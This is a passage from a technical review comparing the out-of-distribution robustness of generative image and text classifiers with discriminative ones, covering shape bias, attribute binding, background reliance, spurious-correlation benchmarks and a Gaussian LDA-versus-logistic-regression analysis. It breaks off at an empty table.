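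Clark and Jaini report that Imagen named the shape correctly on 84.4% of these images, Stable Diffusion on 72.5% and CLIP on 51.6%. CLIP was at least as accurate as the generators on ImageNet, so both generators have higher effective robustness here than CLIP with one prompt, provided that the baseline slopes upwards. This result is hard to extend to other shifts because the scores depend on a model's preference for shape as well as its ability to recognise it. An image of a cat with an elephant's skin has no obviously correct label, but the test counts only "cat" as correct.

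Generative training may not be necessary for a strong shape bias, since a ResNet-50 trained and tested with diffusion-style noise reached 78%. Imagen's low input resolution could also increase its shape bias by removing fine texture, although Stable Diffusion has a shape bias of 93% at 512 × 512 pixels.

Error consistency measures whether a model and a person get the same images wrong, after correcting for chance. If c is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, then

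κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

If two observers are each right 70% of the time, e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A value of 0.31, which is Imagen's, would then mean that they are both right or both wrong on 71% of the images instead of 58%. Imagen has the highest value of any model tested, but people still agree with one another considerably more. Generators in general don't share Imagen's advantage, since Stable Diffusion matches one-prompt CLIP and Parti is below it.

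### Matching attributes to objects

In a picture of a yellow sphere and a grey cube, CLIP can detect yellow but not which object is yellow. Clark and Jaini tested models on computer-generated scenes like this, using pairs of descriptions such as "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere". CLIP picked the right description 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Stable Diffusion reached 59% and Imagen 73%. When the descriptions covered both objects, with their colours either correct or swapped, CLIP scored 54%, Stable Diffusion 85% and Imagen 100%. Stable Diffusion was no better than chance when the task involved left and right.

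Clark and Jaini suggest that the generators benefit from cross-attention, which lets the image network use individual words while it processes the picture. CLIP compresses the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end. If so, the generators' advantage would come partly from their architecture, and a contrastive model that processed images and text together could share that part.

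*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar et al., 2026) tested the same ability in Stable Diffusion 2, with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 as the baseline. For scenes with two fruits or vegetables in their natural colours, OpenCLIP chose the right colour for the named object in 11.2% of cases and the other object's colour in 86.7%. Stable Diffusion also did poorly but made this mistake less often, choosing the right colour in 21.2% of cases and the other object's colour in 64.0%.

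Fathi and colleagues score the models' mistakes as (wrong-object rate − correct rate + 1) / 2, which is 0 if the model always chooses correctly and 1 if it always picks the other object's attribute. Stable Diffusion has the lower score in all seven categories they tested, including shape, size and temperature. A lower score doesn't always mean better recognition, because choosing neither attribute also brings the score towards 0.5. Stable Diffusion has the better score for materials and textures, for example, even though it was right only 7.9% of the time and OpenCLIP was right 25.9% of the time. For size and temperature, when there were effectively two possible answers, Stable Diffusion was right about half the time, while OpenCLIP was right only 34% of the time for size and 26% for temperature. Stable Diffusion seems to be guessing on these two attributes, while OpenCLIP is systematically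 wrong.

### Changed backgrounds

A diffusion classifier adds up prediction errors over the whole image, so large areas count more than small ones, which can be a weakness when the object is small. Fathi and colleagues showed Stable Diffusion and OpenCLIP scenes of two to five objects, one much larger than the others. Each scene came with a correct caption and a caption that got one object wrong. When the wrong word referred to the largest object, Stable Diffusion chose the correct caption 95.3% of the time. When it referred to a smaller object and the captions named the largest object last, accuracy fell to 58.5%. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%. Clark and Jaini had similarly noticed that Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object.

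Backgrounds are usually large too. Fathi and colleagues tested 525 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes with their original backgrounds, with altered backgrounds and with no background.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
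| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting colours lowered Stable Diffusion's score by 14.7 points and OpenCLIP's by 5.5, while conflicting textures lowered them by 19.1 and 7.4 points. Fathi and colleagues conclude that diffusion classifiers depend far more on the background than OpenCLIP does.

The difference is less clear after allowing for ID accuracy, because Stable Diffusion also makes more mistakes on the original photographs. With a conflicting colour, the odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) rise 3.2-fold for Stable Diffusion and 3.4-fold for OpenCLIP. With a conflicting texture, they rise 4.1-fold and 4.3-fold. A baseline with a slope of 1 on the logit scale would multiply every model's odds of an error by the same factor, so the two models would be about equally robust relative to it. The baseline's real slope is unknown,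 and OpenCLIP's factors are imprecise because it made only about 13 errors on the originals.

Removing the background, by contrast, raises the odds of an error 2.5-fold for Stable Diffusion but hardly changes them for OpenCLIP. This is better evidence that Stable Diffusion relies more on the background, although the blank area may also cause errors in a model that predicts noise over the whole image.

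Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and training objective from the earlier version, also did worse when the background texture changed. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7%. Although it is the newer generator, it was a weak classifier in this test even on the original photographs.

### The missing comparison on the same image-text pairs

The cleanest test would be to train a generator and a contrastive model on the same captioned images, then measure the effective robustness of both. None of the studies by Li and colleagues, Clark and Jaini, Jaini and colleagues, and Fathi and colleagues included this test. Clark and Jaini say that training models of the same size on the same data would be ideal but very expensive.

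The comparison uses Imagen and CLIP, which differ in several ways at once. Imagen's image generator has 2 billion parameters, while CLIP has about 400 million. CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, and Imagen on about 5 billion. OpenAI designed CLIP to transfer to tasks such as classification, whereas Google built Imagen to generate pictures.

Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 are the closest match, since they share a text encoder, but they differ in their training images and image network. A fairer comparison could train both models on the same subset of a public collection such as LAION and use a text encoder trained only on text for both. It would also need several models of each kind, at different sizes or stages of training, to fit a baseline through more than two points.

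## Results on datasets with spurious correlations

Researchers can train a diffusion model on a small labelled dataset in about three days with a single graphics card, so it is practical to train generative and discriminative classifiers on the same images. Li, Kumar and Pathak did this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (ICLR 2025). They chose datasets on which a classifier can do well on ordinary test images by relying on a spurious feature.

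### The four image datasets

**Waterbirds** combines photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background is a spurious feature.

**CelebA** has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. Very few of the blond people are men. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair and then misclassify blond men.

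**Camelyon17**, the tumour-detection dataset, has training images from three hospitals and OOD test images from a fourth. Hospitals stain slides and collect samples differently, so visual clues that work at the first three may fail at the fourth.

**FMoW** consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Its 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013 and its 22,108 OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy also varies between regions of the world, so the usual measure is accuracy on the later images from the region where the classifier is least accurate.

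In Waterbirds and CelebA, a group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as blond men in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy replaces OOD accuracy in the effective robustness calculation for both datasets.

### Training without knowledge of the shift

For each dataset, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a diffusion model from scratch with the default settings for image generation. Each model uses a U-Net, a convolutional network with 395 million parameters. To classify an image, they used 100 noise samples per label, and for FMoW they then added 400 samples for each of the five best-scoring labels.

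They compared it with ResNets of 50, 101 and 152 layers, also trained from scratch, and tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained the ResNets in four ways:

- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss.
- Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one network to rely on easy clues and uses it to find the images on which a second network should concentrate.
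- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, finds the training images with a high loss, and trains a second network on extra copies of them.
- RWY/DFR samples every class equally often. DFR normally balances the spurious feature as well, but that requires labels for it.

Li, Kumar and Pathak used only ID validation images to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They picked the model with the highest class-balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. This is realistic, since developers seldom know in advance how the data will shift, but it disadvantages methods that people usually tune with group labels. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) used group labels for validation and started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Their JTT model scored 75.1% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 42.1% for Li, Kumar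 and Pathak's.

The table gives ID accuracy followed by accuracy under the shift, which is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, OOD accuracy for Camelyon17, and worst-region OOD accuracy for FMoW.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | RWY/DFR | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 86.4% / 28.9% | 88.1% / 32.9% | 90.8% / 31.6% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 90.8% / 34.0% | 91.9% / 42.1% | 94.1% / 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
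| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 66.3% | 88.1% / 65.8% | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 49.6% / 31.0% | 52.1% / 31.8% | 39.3% / 26.1% | 62.8% / 35.8% |

The diffusion classifier has the highest accuracy under all four shifts, but its lead over the best baseline ranges from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to 0.5 on CelebA. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, an autoregressive text classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy (61.4%, against 58.1% for the best baseline), but its in-distribution accuracy is about 10 points lower than that baseline's.

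### Which of the gains are effective robustness

Li, Kumar and Pathak also plotted ID accuracy against accuracy under the shift for many models. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the diffusion classifier had higher accuracy than the discriminative models on both measures but fell on the same line. Its higher accuracy under the shift is expected given its higher ID accuracy, so it has no clear effective robustness on these datasets.

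On Waterbirds, this conclusion depends on extending the line, because no baseline in the table has an ID accuracy above 90.8%. A result from Seo and Han supports the conclusion. Their ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, had an average accuracy of 97.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%. That is close to the diffusion classifier's 96.8% and 79.4%, although the two papers may calculate average accuracy differently. A discriminative model can apparently achieve similar accuracies when it is pretrained on extra photographs.

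On CelebA, the diffusion classifier was above the baseline's line. It was 1.2 points less accurate than ERM in-distribution but 18.9 points more accurate on the worst group. If the line slopes upwards, this is a large amount of effective robustness.

Li, Kumar and Pathak say the same is "potentially" true on Camelyon17, where their results were noisy. The diffusion classifier's ID accuracy there was also 3.1 points higher than the best baseline's, which might account for part of its lead. More importantly, Camelyon17 has no reliable baseline trend line, and the diffusion classifier's 90.8% is within the wide range that Miller and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

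Two more datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, come from BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones. The training and test images of a broad class show different subclasses, such as different breeds of dog. The diffusion classifier had effective robustness on both datasets, and much more on Entity-30. Li, Kumar and Pathak took the discriminative results from the original BREEDS paper instead of training the models themselves. Some of those models used stronger augmentation or adversarial training, so the baseline isn't limited to models with standard training. These datasets also test whether a model recognises unfamiliar members of a class more than whether it relies on a known spurious feature.

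### Checkpoints of one run

In the plots for the four image datasets, each point for a discriminative model comes from a separate training run. The diffusion points all come from a single run, with the network saved at different stages of training (checkpoints). They show how accuracy changes during that run, but not how much it would vary if the model were retrained. If lucky initial weights put one checkpoint above the line, they could do the same for the others.

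Across Seo and Han's three runs of ordinary training on CelebA, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If diffusion models vary by a similar amount between runs, the 0.5-point lead over RWY/DFR could easily be due to chance, though the 18.9-point lead over ERM is less likely to be.

The checkpoints of one model can also follow a different trend from separately trained models. Early stopping moves ordinary networks along the baseline line on CIFAR-10, but Teney and colleagues found a negative trend within training runs on Camelyon17. The two kinds of trend therefore aren't directly comparable, at least on that dataset.

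### Could a decision threshold explain the CelebA result?

The RWY/DFR baseline only balances the two classes, but it raises ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 18.4 points. It almost matches the diffusion classifier on the worst group and is 2.9 points more accurate in-distribution. The diffusion classifier's advantage over ERM might therefore come from how readily it predicts "blond" rather than from better features.

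Blond hair is the rarer label, and blond men are the hardest group. A classifier that predicts "blond" more often will get more blond men right and more people with other hair colours wrong. The diffusion classifier has such a preference compared with ERM, because choosing the label with the smallest error amounts to using a uniform class prior. If π is the share of people who are blond, Bayes' theorem gives

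p(blond | x) / p(not blond | x) = [p(x | blond) / p(x | not blond)] × π / (1 − π)

With a uniform prior, a generative classifier predicts "blond" whenever p(x | blond) is greater than p(x | not blond). By Bayes' rule, this happens when p(blond | x) is above π, the proportion of people who are blond. If 15% of people are blond, the classifier's threshold for predicting "blond" is therefore 15%, whereas an ordinary discriminative classifier's is 50%. A diffusion classifier only approximates these likelihoods, so its actual threshold may differ.

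Seo and Han changed the threshold of discriminative classifiers directly. Their method multiplies the score for one class by a constant s. With two classes, the classifier then predicts "blond" when

s · p(blond | x) > 1 − p(blond | x), or p(blond | x) > 1 / (1 + s)

They chose the s that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images and applied it to the test images without retraining the network. The table compares their results on CelebA with the diffusion classifier's.

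| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ERM | 95.5% | 34.5% |
| ResNet-18, ERM, new threshold | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| ResNet-18, class reweighting | 94.2% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-18, class reweighting, new threshold | 91.7% | 82.7% |
| Diffusion classifier | 91.2% | 69.4% |

Changing only the threshold raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 47.6 points and lowered its average accuracy by 3.3 points. With its original threshold, the class-reweighted ResNet-18 performed almost identically to the RWY/DFR baseline. With a new threshold, its average accuracy was about the same as the diffusion classifier's, and its worst-group accuracy was 13.3 points higher.

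This shows that a threshold can produce the trade-off seen on CelebA, but does not establish that one caused it there. Seo and Han used networks pretrained on ImageNet, and they chose s using group labels, which Li, Kumar and Pathak deliberately avoided. The method does not need many labels, though. With 1% of the validation set, worst-group accuracy still averaged 79.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

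The trade-off also weakens the inference from accuracy to effective robustness, because that inference depends on the baseline sloping upwards. Among models that differ in their threshold, worst-group accuracy can rise as average accuracy falls, so the baseline can slope downwards. It would be better to vary the threshold of both kinds of classifier and compare their worst-group accuracies at the same ID accuracy, which Li, Kumar and Pathak did not do.

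They do offer some evidence that their model learned more than a different threshold. When they generated CelebA images from the same starting noise at successive checkpoints, the later images were more likely to show blond men. Training had apparently weakened the network's association between hair colour and gender, although generated images don't show how much this affects classification.

The threshold is a poor explanation for the results on Waterbirds and FMoW. Changing it raised Seo and Han's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 81.6%, with no loss of average accuracy, and on FMoW from 34.5% to 35.7%. The diffusion classifier's lead on Waterbirds was nearly nine times as large as the 5.3-point gain from changing the threshold.

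### Controls for size and pretraining

The U-Net has about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, so its size might explain its accuracy. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this by comparing the three sizes of ResNet. Larger ones did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW accuracy improved only from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101. This makes size an unlikely explanation, but even ResNet-152 is far smaller than the U-Net.

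The model sizes matched exactly only for text. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for a network trained discriminatively and 61.4% for the same network trained generatively. Training it both to predict the label and to model comments without a label gave 35.4%, so learning to model the text was not enough by itself to raise worst-group accuracy. The generative version again had much lower ID accuracy (79.8%, against 91.4%), and a different threshold might explain part of both differences here too.

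Making the generative model larger improved both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on FMoW. But on Camelyon17, a smaller diffusion model was significantly more accurate out-of-distribution than one 5.5 times its size. Li, Kumar and Pathak suggest that the larger model overfits the limited training data.

Pretraining could also have given the diffusion classifier an unfair advantage. The diffusion network itself started from scratch, but it worked on images compressed by an encoder that had learned from other data. As a control, they replaced this encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a simple statistical method of compression. They cut each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and reduced every patch to four numbers, using only images from the dataset in question. Their results differ between datasets:

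| Encoder | Waterbirds, ID / worst group | CelebA, ID / worst group | Camelyon17, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 96.8% / 79.4% | 91.2% / 69.4% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| PCA | 93.8% / 61.7% | 91.3% / 71.1% | 98.7% / 93.8% |

Pretraining the encoder doesn't explain the results on CelebA or Camelyon17, where PCA did slightly better than the pretrained encoder. On Waterbirds, switching to PCA lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.7 points, more than a third of the lead over the best baseline. Some of that loss may come from PCA's cruder compression rather than the lack of pretraining. The remaining lead of 28.8 points is large.

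In the last control, Li, Kumar and Pathak gave the discriminative classifier extra data by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. Its accuracy improved, but its effective robustness stayed well below the diffusion classifier's. They tested this only on CelebA and did not vary the threshold. Pretraining seems to help much more on Waterbirds, judging by Seo and Han's ResNet-50.

### The 2026 rerun with transformers

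Sudakov and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the datasets, using transformers for both kinds of classifier. For the discriminative models, they trained ViTs from scratch and averaged each result over three runs. Besides ERM and RWY, they tested σ-stitching, a modified loss meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The generative models were DiT and RandAR, the autoregressive model that averages over random token orders. They again selected models by class-balanced accuracy on ID validation images.

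The table gives the results for the smaller of two model sizes, B, with the same pairs of accuracies as before.

| Model | Camelyon17 | CelebA | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ERM | 94.6% / 58.1% | 93.9% / 34.2% | 31.0% / 13.7% |
| ViT-B, RWY | 94.5% / 57.8% | 92.3% / 42.6% | 29.1% / 13.9% |
| ViT-B, σ-stitching | 93.8% / 66.7% | 92.6% / 46.1% | – |
| DiT-B | 99.2% / 58.6% | 89.9% / 60.1% | 57.1% / 28.1% |
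| RandAR-B, raster order | 99.0% / 64.7% | 89.7% / 57.2% | 42.3% / 20.5% |
| RandAR-B, random orders | 99.2% / 78.3% | 90.8% / 60.0% | 56.3% / 27.6% |

On Camelyon17, the advantage of diffusion classifiers disappeared. DiT-B was almost perfect on images from the training hospitals but had about the same OOD accuracy as the ordinary ViT-B. The larger DiT-L had 99.5% ID accuracy but did worse OOD, at 52.5%, slightly below the ordinary ViT-L's 53.8%. The earlier U-Net, trained with the same kind of objective, had reached 90.8% on the same OOD test.

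The switch to transformers probably caused part of this drop, since the discriminative baseline, ERM, also fell, from 78.3% with ResNets to 58.1% with ViT-B. But the diffusion classifier fell further, and its lead over ERM shrank from 12.5 points to 0.5. The two studies also used different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only reason. Generative training alone does not make a classifier robust to images from a new hospital.

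RandAR-B had a much higher OOD accuracy than DiT-B at the same ID accuracy, and RandAR-L still reached 76.3% OOD. The raster-order version of RandAR-L had the same 99.6% ID accuracy as the random-order version, but its OOD accuracy was only 50.1%, which is no better than chance. Both versions are generative, so the 26-point difference comes from the token order. Even RandAR-B's OOD accuracy of 78.3% only equals that of the ordinary ResNet baseline in the 2025 experiment.

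The CelebA result held up better. All the generative models had much higher worst-group accuracy than the ViTs, and class balancing did not close the gap this time. RandAR-L scored 92.0% in-distribution and 63.9% on the worst group, compared with 91.4% and 45.3% for a ViT-L with RWY. The uniform class prior is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between these transformers. However, the 2025 RWY/DFR baseline, a ResNet, scored 94.1% and 68.9%, higher on both measures than any generative model in the rerun. Sudakov and colleagues did not adjust the thresholds either.

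On FMoW, DiT-B and RandAR-B were about twice as accurate as the ViTs, both in-distribution (ID) and in the worst region. But the ViTs were weak baselines, with ID accuracies at least 20 points below the earlier ERM ResNet's 51.1%. That ResNet's worst-region accuracy was 27.5%, almost the same as that of DiT-B and RandAR-B, although its ID accuracy was 5 to 6 points lower. The rerun is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that generative classifiers can be more accurate on FMoW without having effective robustness.

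## Why a generative training objective might change out-of-distribution accuracy

Some generative classifiers do better on sketches or minority groups than their in-distribution accuracy predicts, and others don't. Researchers have suggested three explanations for the gains. Modelling the whole image may make a network learn more than a shortcut. Training on noised images may make a network more robust, whatever the training objective. The benefit may instead come from predicting each part of an image from many different contexts.

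With unlimited data and a perfect fit, generative and discriminative training would give the same predictions on images like the training ones, because Bayes' theorem turns the correct p(x | y) into the correct p(y | x). Each explanation therefore concerns either what a network learns from limited data or how an imperfect network's errors add up when it classifies.

### Learning more than the shortcut

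A discriminative network learns little from an image once it classifies that image correctly and confidently. With two classes, if p is the probability of the correct label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score has size 1 − p. Suppose the water in a photograph of a duck is enough for the network to give "waterbird" a probability of 0.99. The derivative is then 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, so the photograph barely changes the network, even if the network has learned nothing about ducks. A generative model's loss covers the whole image, so modelling the water alone does not make it small. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative training therefore gives a steadier learning signal.

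They tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. For each comment, they measured the gradient norm ‖∇L(x, y)‖, the size of the loss's derivative with respect to all the network's weights. They averaged these norms within each group and divided by the majority group's average at epoch 5 to compare different networks. In the discriminative network, the majority's gradients soon vanished, while the minority's started high but eventually decayed too. In the generative network, the two groups had similar gradient norms throughout, and these rose slightly during training.

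This is good evidence that the discriminative network runs out of training signal, but weaker evidence about the generative one. As Li, Kumar and Pathak point out, a generative model's gradient on a single example never reaches zero, because some change to the weights can always make that example more likely. The gradient norm would stay high even if most of the gradient came from words unrelated to toxicity.

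Another possibility is that modelling the input simply gives a network better features, as generative pretraining does. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this by moving the label. Their generative classifier reads a label token first and then predicts every word of the comment. When the label token comes last, the same network learns to predict the words without a label, and then the label from the words. Over a whole comment, the two objectives differ only in how they split up one quantity:

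log p(y) + log p(x | y) = log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

A perfect model would therefore do equally well on both. In practice, the label-last network did far worse on the worst group than the label-first network, and no better than a network trained only to predict the label.

Since both networks had to predict every word, the difference may come from how they use their features to choose a label. The label-last network predicts the label in one step, and that prediction can depend on a shortcut. In the label-first network, every word whose probability depends on the label contributes to the decision. A different decision threshold may also explain part of the label-first network's lead.

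Both tests used text, and the closest evidence from images is less clear. Sudakov and colleagues tested DAT, an image network with a combined generative and discriminative objective. It scored 76.4% on ImageNet and 36.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, almost the same as DiT-L (77.1% and 36.1%). DAT's effective robustness, relative to the line through their five ResNets, is about 10 points on ImageNet-Sketch and zero on ImageNet-R. Training a discriminative network to also model the images may therefore help it on sketches. But DAT also uses adversarial training, which could alone explain the result.

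If modelling the image is what helps, a model should classify better as its fit improves. Li, Kumar and Pathak found this within single training runs. On CelebA, class-balanced accuracy rose as the diffusion loss on validation images fell, and on Waterbirds it dropped when overfitting pushed the loss back up. Good-looking samples are not necessary, however. The CelebA model already had 90% class-balanced accuracy when its generated faces still had obvious flaws. One can even mix in any distribution q that ignores the label:

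p̃(x | y) = λ p(x | y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

For two labels a and b, p̃(x | a) − p̃(x | b) = λ [p(x | a) − p(x | b)], which has the same sign as p(x | a) − p(x | b). The mixture therefore classifies every image as p does, even when λ is small and most of the mixture's samples come from q.

### A shortcut with Gaussian features

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied an artificial problem that is simple enough to work out by hand. The label y is −1 or +1, and each example has the following features:

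- a core feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ
- a spurious feature, equal to yB with probability ρ = 0.9 and to −yB otherwise
- about a thousand noise features, each with mean 0 and variance σ_noise², unrelated to the label

The minority group is the 10% of examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone is enough to classify almost every example correctly, because the boundary at 0 is 6.7 standard deviations from either class mean.

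The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means μ₊ and μ₋ but a shared covariance matrix Σ, and picks the class that makes the example more probable. The choice depends on a weighted sum of the features, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Here the features are independent given the label, so each feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class.

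For the core feature, the means differ by 2 and the variance is σ², so

w_core = 2 / σ²

The spurious feature has mean yB(2ρ − 1), so its class means differ by 2B(2ρ − 1). Its square is always B², so its variance within a class is B² − B²(2ρ − 1)² = 4ρ(1 − ρ)B². This gives

w_spu = 2B(2ρ − 1) / [4ρ(1 − ρ)B²]

and the ratio of the two weights is

w_spu / w_core = (2ρ − 1)σ² / [4ρ(1 − ρ)B]

With B = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.8σ² / 0.36 = 2.22σ², which is 0.05 for σ = 0.15 and 0.80 for σ = 0.6. LDA therefore gives the shortcut very little weight when the core feature varies little within each class, but gives it heavy weight when the core feature varies a lot.

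The discriminative method is logistic regression, which fits p(y | x) directly. With unlimited data, it would learn the correct log-odds,

log [p(+1 | x) / p(−1 | x)] = (2/σ²) x_core + (1/B) log[ρ/(1 − ρ)] x_spu

so its ratio of weights would be σ² log(9) / 2B. For B = 1 this is 0.025 or 0.40, half of LDA's value in each case. LDA gives the shortcut too much weight because it treats a feature with only two possible values as Gaussian. The table shows what the ideal weights would mean for accuracy when σ = 0.6.

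| Method, with ideal weights | Spurious weight / core weight | Overall accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.80 | 96.2% | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 97.5% | 84.3% |
| Core feature only | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2% |

When σ = 0.15, both methods would be almost perfect on both groups. Any advantage of LDA must therefore come from learning faster from limited data, not from converging to a better solution.

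Li, Kumar and Pathak found this in simulations with 1,024 noise features and σ_noise² = 0.36, repeated with 25 random seeds. At σ = 0.15, the two methods had similar ID accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group and had essentially no accuracy gap between the groups. It gave the shortcut almost no weight even with 16 training examples, while logistic regression stopped relying on it only with thousands of examples. At σ = 0.6, LDA was less accurate than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the minority group, as expected from the ideal weights.

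### Why logistic regression relies on the shortcut

When a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss leads to the max-margin solution. Up to scale, this is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With many noise features, small weights are enough to memorise individual examples. The noise part of one example has a length of about √(1,024 × 0.36) = 19.2, so a weight vector of length 1/19.2, or about 0.05, in that direction raises the example's score by 1.

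A rough calculation shows the effect for 32 training examples, 29 from the majority and 3 from the minority, with B = 1. Assume that the core feature is exactly y and that the noise parts of different examples are at right angles to one another, which is nearly true in so many dimensions. The noise features then have to make up the missing score, which is 1 − w_core − w_spu for a majority example and 1 − w_core + w_spu for a minority one. The max-margin solution minimises

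w_core² + w_spu² + [29(1 − w_core − w_spu)² + 3(1 − w_core + w_spu)²] / 369

where 369 is the squared length of an example's noise part. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w_core = 0.076 and w_spu = 0.060. The shortcut gets 79% of the core feature's weight, compared with 5% in ideal LDA. The shortcut helps with 29 examples, and memorising the other 3 costs little. On new examples the memorised noise is useless, and the classifier would be right about 81% of the time in the majority and 54% in the minority.

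### When the discriminative method wins

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared the two methods over many values of B and σ_noise², using 32 training examples and 1,024 features. They coloured each combination by which method was better in-distribution and which was better under the shift, and called the resulting maps generalization phase diagrams.

| Noise features | Better ID | Better OOD | Datasets with the same pattern |
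|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | – |
| Moderate, with a strong enough shortcut | Logistic regression | LDA | CelebA, CivilComments |
| Strong | LDA | LDA | Waterbirds, FMoW |

When the noise features are weak, memorising the minority examples is hard, so logistic regression has to fit them with the core feature. Moderate noise allows some memorising, but a strong shortcut still keeps in-distribution accuracy high. When the noise is strong, logistic regression overfits so badly that LDA beats it in-distribution too. LDA is very rarely better only in-distribution. Camelyon17 lies on the boundary between the last two rows.

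A stronger shortcut should also favour LDA. Doubling B halves LDA's ideal weight on the spurious feature, so the feature contributes the same amount to the score. The max-margin solution doesn't correct for this, because a larger feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. But in later diagrams with a larger σ, LDA relies more on both the spurious and noise features.

Effective robustness is clearest in the middle row of the table, where LDA has lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy. If the baseline slopes upwards, LDA must be above it. In the last row, LDA could be above the baseline or further along it.

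The diagrams show how such patterns can arise, but they can't be used to predict which one a real dataset will show. There is no obvious way to measure B or σ_noise² in photographs, so Li, Kumar and Pathak placed each dataset according to its results. The ratio of weights suggests that a generative classifier should lose its advantage when the real features of an object vary much more within a class than the shortcut does. One could test this on images by making the objects more varied while keeping the backgrounds fixed.

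Several results don't fit the idea that modelling the whole image makes a classifier robust. VAR and SiT both model whole images but fall below the ResNet line on ImageNet-R. DiT is barely better than an ordinary vision transformer under the Camelyon17 shift. The idea also doesn't explain why two models with the same generative objective can vary greatly in robustness when only their token order differs.

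### Training on noised images

Chen and colleagues attribute DiT's advantage on sketches to its denoising training, because A-VARC+ and IBINN, an older generative classifier, don't share that advantage.

MeanFlow, the few-step generator, is a counterexample in Chen and colleagues' own results. It also learns from images mixed with noise, but as a classifier it scored 50.3% on ImageNet-100 and only 3.9% on sketches, while IBINN scored 51.1% and 14.6%. They found that MeanFlow made larger prediction errors than DiT and suggest that its training target is noisier, so it may just be a poor classifier. Even so, training on noised images was not enough to make it robust.

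Denoising also isn't necessary for an advantage on sketches. Sudakov and colleagues trained a raster-order RandAR-L, which predicts tokens one by one and has no denoising objective. Its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same as ResNet-18's (70.1% and 70.6%), but it scored 30.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with ResNet-18's 21.2%. VAR's poor results on sketches are therefore probably due to some feature other than its lack of denoising.

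Sudakov and colleagues trained the random-order RandAR-L with slight noise added to the image encoder's output, but this didn't appear to make it more robust either. With the noise, effective robustness relative to the ResNet line fell from 8.7 to 7.1 points on ImageNet-R and from 13.7 to 12.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Both drops are within sampling error, and the noise is much milder than the noise used in diffusion training.

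Jaini and colleagues ran the most direct test by training a ResNet-50, a discriminative network, on images with added diffusion noise. They suspected that noise hides fine texture before it hides an object's overall shape, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on shape. Across the models they compared, shape bias correlated (r = 0.59) with accuracy on blurred images, which also lack fine texture.

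For each training image x, they drew a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computed

x′ = √u · x + √(1 − u) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise. At u = 0.5, the image keeps 71% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Because this made the task much harder, they trained for 300 epochs instead of the usual 90. The table shows averages over the 17 shifted datasets, except for shape bias, which comes from images with conflicting shape and texture.

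| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
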